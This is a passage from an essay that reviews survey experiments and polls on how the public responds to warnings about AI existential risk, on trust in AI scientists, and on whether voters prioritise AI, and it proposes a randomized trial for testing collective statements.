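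The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but participants had read only five headlines. They still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. The main question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who had learned only that a catastrophe was possible could give a higher rating.

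Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common criticism that researchers who warn of extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they found no such drop. So there is no consistent sign that people who read about extinction care less about bias or lost jobs. But critics also worry about how legislators, funders and editors divide their limited time and money, and an experiment on newspaper readers can't settle that.

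An experiment like this shows how a warning affects its readers, but not which warning works best. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. There were three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Over fifteen rounds, each person saw each message about three times.

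Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second worst in most groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth of six. The researchers suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

The result is useful to a campaigner choosing a slogan, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail, because the method only ranks messages against each other. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had strongly moved people to act. The study had no control group and didn't check whether respondents later signed or wrote anything. Three messages are also too few to judge a theme by, since a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. The lead researcher works for the Seismic Foundation,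 which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The foundation has an interest in knowing which messages work, but also in showing that its preferred strategy is right.

A longer argument may change people's views more than a slogan does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk Soares gave in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 50 minutes answering questions from Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and from the audience. The format resembled that of the physicians' symposiums of the 1980s.

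About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Fifty-four of the 89 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average rose by about 6 points. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

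This audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. There was also no control group. After hearing an author argue for an hour that AI will kill everyone, attendees could easily guess which answer he hoped for, and nobody asked them again a month later. The talk probably persuaded some newcomers, at least for an evening, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have gone.

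None of these studies tested whether it matters to the public that many experts have signed a collective statement. The closest experiments used messages about AI's benefits rather than warnings. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested the "gateway belief" model, in which people who learn that experts agree revise their own beliefs and then their support for a policy. In two experiments, messages about scientific agreement on AI's benefits led people to think that more experts agreed, which in turn raised hope, favourable beliefs and support for AI research.

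A warning might work the same way, but evidence from climate science gives reason for doubt. When researchers tell people how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, people correct their estimate of the agreement substantially, but their worry and their support for public action barely change. That message reports a real consensus, and AI researchers could not honestly claim a similar one on extinction.

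### Does the public trust AI scientists?

A signature helps only if readers trust the person who signed. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked random samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 Americans to rate three groups of scientists from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
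|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all items | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Survey respondents thought AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. AI scientists' worst score was on unintended consequences, which is roughly what the researchers' own warnings are about. Much of this distrust may therefore be aimed at the people building AI, and a researcher who warns about her own field might escape it. Or the public might trust her even less, because she admits her profession is doing something dangerous. The survey didn't distinguish researchers who warn from researchers who build, and many do both.

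People's opinions of AI scientists hardly depend on their politics, which gives AI scientists one advantage over climate scientists. Ideology explained about 2 percent of the variation in people's ratings of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 17 percent for scientists in general and 31 percent for climate scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also concluded from a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 that AI was not a polarised issue. The survey did find a partisan divide over whether scientists can be trusted to keep the public's interests in mind, and that divide could extend to AI researchers if people start to see them as just another kind of scientist.

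This advantage may already be shrinking. In June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. At about the same time, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought it was advancing too quickly. In mid-September, Trump denounced the warnings as a conspiracy. A few days later, 53 percent of Democrats but 29 percent of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A question about *very* serious risks may divide the parties more than one about speed, so Trump's remarks may not have caused the larger gap. But the experiments on political endorsements suggest that once voters connect a warning with the other party, many will have less trust in the people who give it.

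### How to test a real statement

No published trial appears to have compared people who read a real collective statement by AI researchers with similar people who did not. Such a trial would not be hard to run. Researchers could take the next major statement and randomly divide a national sample into five groups.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A neutral text about AI of the same length |
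| Unsigned | The statement alone |
| Scientists | The statement, naming university scientists who signed it |
| Scientists and executives | The same, also naming company heads who signed it |
| Scientists and survey | The statement and its scientists, with survey figures on how many AI researchers agree and disagree |

The difference between the unsigned group and the comparison group would show the effect of the statement alone. Adding the scientists' names would show how much their authority matters. Naming the company heads might make the statement more convincing, because they know the technology, or less convincing, because readers suspect marketing. The last group would show whether the warning still persuades readers who learn how divided the field is. The experiment would not require deception, because a researcher can truthfully name different signatories of the same text.

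Participants would then say how many AI researchers they think share the concern, how dangerous they think AI is, and whether they support a specific measure with a stated cost. They should also rate how much they trust AI scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a climate experiment with 2,545 Americans, is a good model because it examined how a consensus message changes people's views of the scientists as well as of the climate. Finally, each participant could choose whether to send a short message to a member of Congress, which takes more effort than ticking a box.

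The effects will probably be small, so the trial must be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people.

Five groups would total about 7,850 participants. The researchers should repeat the questions a month later. If a third of the participants drop out by then, the study would need to start with nearly 11,800, only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

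Even this trial would measure only how one more warning affects people who have already heard several and are paid to read it. Outside a survey, most people would see at most a headline, often next to a politician's reply. The organisers of a statement could learn more by advertising it in randomly chosen cities, then polling people in those cities and in others where it wasn't advertised.

### Do people care enough to act?

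Eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that human control of AI should be a high priority for the government, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between them, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up for either.

When voters have to choose their most important issues, few choose AI, and those who think it will probably end humanity are only slightly more likely to choose it than other voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, leaving about 2 percent who thought extinction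 likely and included it. So about one in fourteen of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen other voters.

Some people who say extinction is likely may not really expect it to happen to them. Others may expect it but think no politician can do anything about it. Either way, a statement that convinces more people that extinction is likely won't necessarily give them a reason to vote differently.

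People in other countries seem to feel much the same. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also found that hardly anyone had searched online for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A few families' stories appear to have led more people to look up AI regulation than thousands of scientists' signatures did.

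AI has also entered American elections through a local issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterms. Voters can see a data centre and ask a candidate to stop it.

Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how strongly voters would react. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. The magazine's poll ended about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so polling the same voters again would show whether an incident that harmed companies, but few ordinary people, was enough to make AI a priority for them.
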